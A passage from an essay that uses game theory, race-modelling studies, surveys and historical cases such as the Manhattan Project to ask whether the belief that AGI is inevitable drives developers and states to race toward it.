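| Your choice | The other stops | The other races |
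|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Suppose you think the other developer will stop with probability *p*. Stopping is then worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Stopping is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which is when *p* is above one half.

If each developer thinks the other has a 60% chance of stopping, both stop and each gets a payoff of 3. If a persuasive essay arguing that AGI is inevitable lowers that estimate to 40%, both race and each gets 1, even though the technology, the danger and the profits haven't changed. Each then sees the other racing and concludes that the essay was right. In this game, the claim that nobody will stop is true exactly when the developers believe it.

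If racing while the other developer stops is worth 4 instead of 2, the expected value of racing is 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is 1 more than that of stopping, whatever *p* is. Both developers then race even if each is certain that the other would stop. Changing their beliefs about each other would not change this, but a penalty of more than 1 for racing would make both stop.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is better modelled as a trust dilemma than as a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side prefers to race whatever the other does.

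Trust is harder to sustain among many developers. Suppose stopping works out well only if every developer stops, and you think each of your seven rivals is 90% likely to stop, independently of the others. The chance that all seven stop is only about 48%, so with the payoffs of the first game, racing is your better choice.

### Which game the parties think they are in

Roussel and colleagues modelled when pausing would be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states choose whether to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would harm both. If they don't fear the catastrophe much and are nearly level, they are in something like the second game, and racing is the only stable outcome. If they fear it more, they can end up either pausing together or racing together, depending on whether they trust each other. If they fear it enough, each pauses whatever the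 other does.

In this model, belief in inevitability can also do damage without changing what the states think of each other. The surer they are that superintelligence is feasible, the more inclined they are to race, because the leader becomes confident and the laggard becomes desperate. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited now but is growing as people worry more about losing control. Their paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

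The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* talk as if they were in the first game, as does Anthropic when explaining why it wouldn't pause alone. Vernor Vinge and Mechanize's founders describe something like the second game, because they think the advantage of going ahead is too great to resist. Xi has called for coordination and Trump has opposed global rules, but neither has said what he would do if he were sure the other would stop.

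These statements are weak evidence. A developer in the second game does best when its rival stops, so it has a reason to talk as if it were in the first. The answer may also depend on what the developers would be agreeing to. Amodei wants companies to slow down together but calls stopping undesirable, so trust might be enough to get him to slow down but not to stop.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development in a race lasting at least five rounds. An Unsafe choice gave a higher immediate payoff and moved the player 1.5 steps instead of 1, but it raised that player's risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful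 at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either.

In a further, unplanned analysis of 338 participants, the odds of an Unsafe choice were nearly twice as high when the opponent had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often. In any single round, Unsafe had the higher payoff whatever the opponent did, as racing does in the second game, but people who play repeatedly can reward a rival's restraint, so expectations may matter in repeated play too. However, these players were reacting to what they had seen, not to a prediction, and the setback affected only the player who took the risks.

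### Surveys and experiments

Very little direct evidence exists on how many people think AGI is inevitable, or how the belief affects them. Pollsters mostly ask what people want. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (February 2026) reports that 63% of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 71% of Americans surveyed in 2023 supported regulation to slow AI down. Someone could give either majority answer and still believe that nobody can slow AI down.

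The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% of American adults wanted superhuman AI delayed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, or never built. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible, yet around half expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly. Many people apparently expect to be overruled, which is different from thinking that nobody could stop it. In the poll in Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*, 46% of the 1,787 self-selected readers who had answered wanted to stop AI development now and another 30% wanted to delay it, although the headline says that readers think it is too late to stop AI.

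Americans may be wrong about which country leads in AI. In June 2026, 31% of men told Pew Research Center (2026) that China was more advanced and 18% said the United States was. Among women, the figures were 41% and 7%. Amodei says American companies lead by several months. Voters who think their country is behind may be less willing to support a pause, even if it is ahead.

No known experiment has tested whether telling people that AGI is inevitable changes their support for regulation. The closest, *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (Cowgill, Dell’Acqua and Matz, 2020), tested fatalism about bias. About 500 Americans with management experience read two cases about whether a company should adopt an algorithm. Before deciding the second case, a third of them read an article arguing that nobody can fully rid AI of bias. The article lowered their recommendations to adopt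 the algorithm by 0.28 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a typical manager to the 39th percentile. But the article presented a flaw in the technology as unavoidable, and people who read that the technology itself is unavoidable might instead become more willing to accept it.

Other researchers varied what people read about AI's benefits or harms. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that positive messages about AI and the environment reduced support for regulation among 2,142 Americans. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) found that information about deceptive uses of AI increased support for stopping AI altogether. These results show that a short text can change opinions, at least for the length of a survey.

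*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026) reports research on people's sense of control over AI. Some participants in focus groups and interviews had described AI as an external force that was taking over, but after reading that AI isn't conscious, they began to talk about it as something humans can control. The focus groups had only 36 members. The institute also ran survey experiments with 7,867 adults, but these asked whether society can reduce bias in AI, a much easier task than preventing AGI. The message about consciousness also calmed people's fears, so it might make them more confident that they could stop AGI but less interested in doing so.

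Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by telling one group that AGI will come whatever anyone decides and another that it will come unless governments prevent it, then asking both groups whether they support a treaty to prevent AGI and whether they support safety rules. The first group might give up on the treaty but support the rules more strongly, so a single question about "regulation" could miss both effects. Even a clear result would be weak evidence of how these messages affect the few dozen executives and officials whose beliefs matter most.

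### Whether warnings have the same effect

People who warn about superintelligence may be helping to bring it about. To alarm anyone, they have to say that it would be extremely powerful and may be close, and those claims also attract investors. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks fear of extinction helps sustain the hype about AGI, partly because investors can present a risky bet as a duty to humanity. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but Yudkowsky did introduce DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, one of their first investors.

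Technology and Society gives an older example, in which a mistaken belief about a rival helped to start a race and correcting it did not stop the work. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by Leo Szilard, which warned President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium. The warning eventually led to the Manhattan Project, a race against a German programme that never became a sustained effort. By the end of 1944 American investigators had good evidence that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but nearly everyone else continued working on it.

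The effect of a warning depends on its content. Einstein's letter described a weapon that would benefit whoever had it, which raises the payoff from racing alone in the game. A warning that superintelligence would escape its makers lowers that payoff and could turn the second game into the first. But most warnings about AI contain both messages, and listeners can act on whichever they prefer. OpenAI's founders took the danger as a reason to build AGI before somebody less careful did. The charge against the early warnings is therefore partly fair, but it is a poor reason to keep quiet now, because investors already know how powerful AGI might be and are more likely to need reminding of the danger.

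### What belief cannot do

Investors' confidence can't make an infeasible technology work. Around 2000 Intel expected its processors to reach 10 gigahertz within about a decade. The chips ran too hot, Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz Pentium in 2004, and twenty years later its fastest processors ran at about 6 gigahertz. Over the same period chipmakers largely met another confident forecast, that they would keep increasing the number of transistors on a chip.

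Japan's Fifth Generation project prompted rival programmes abroad, as van Lente and Borup would lead us to expect, but none of these programmes produced the promised thinking machines. Belief in AGI can similarly attract funding for more and earlier attempts. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, that funding helps only by letting more people look for it.
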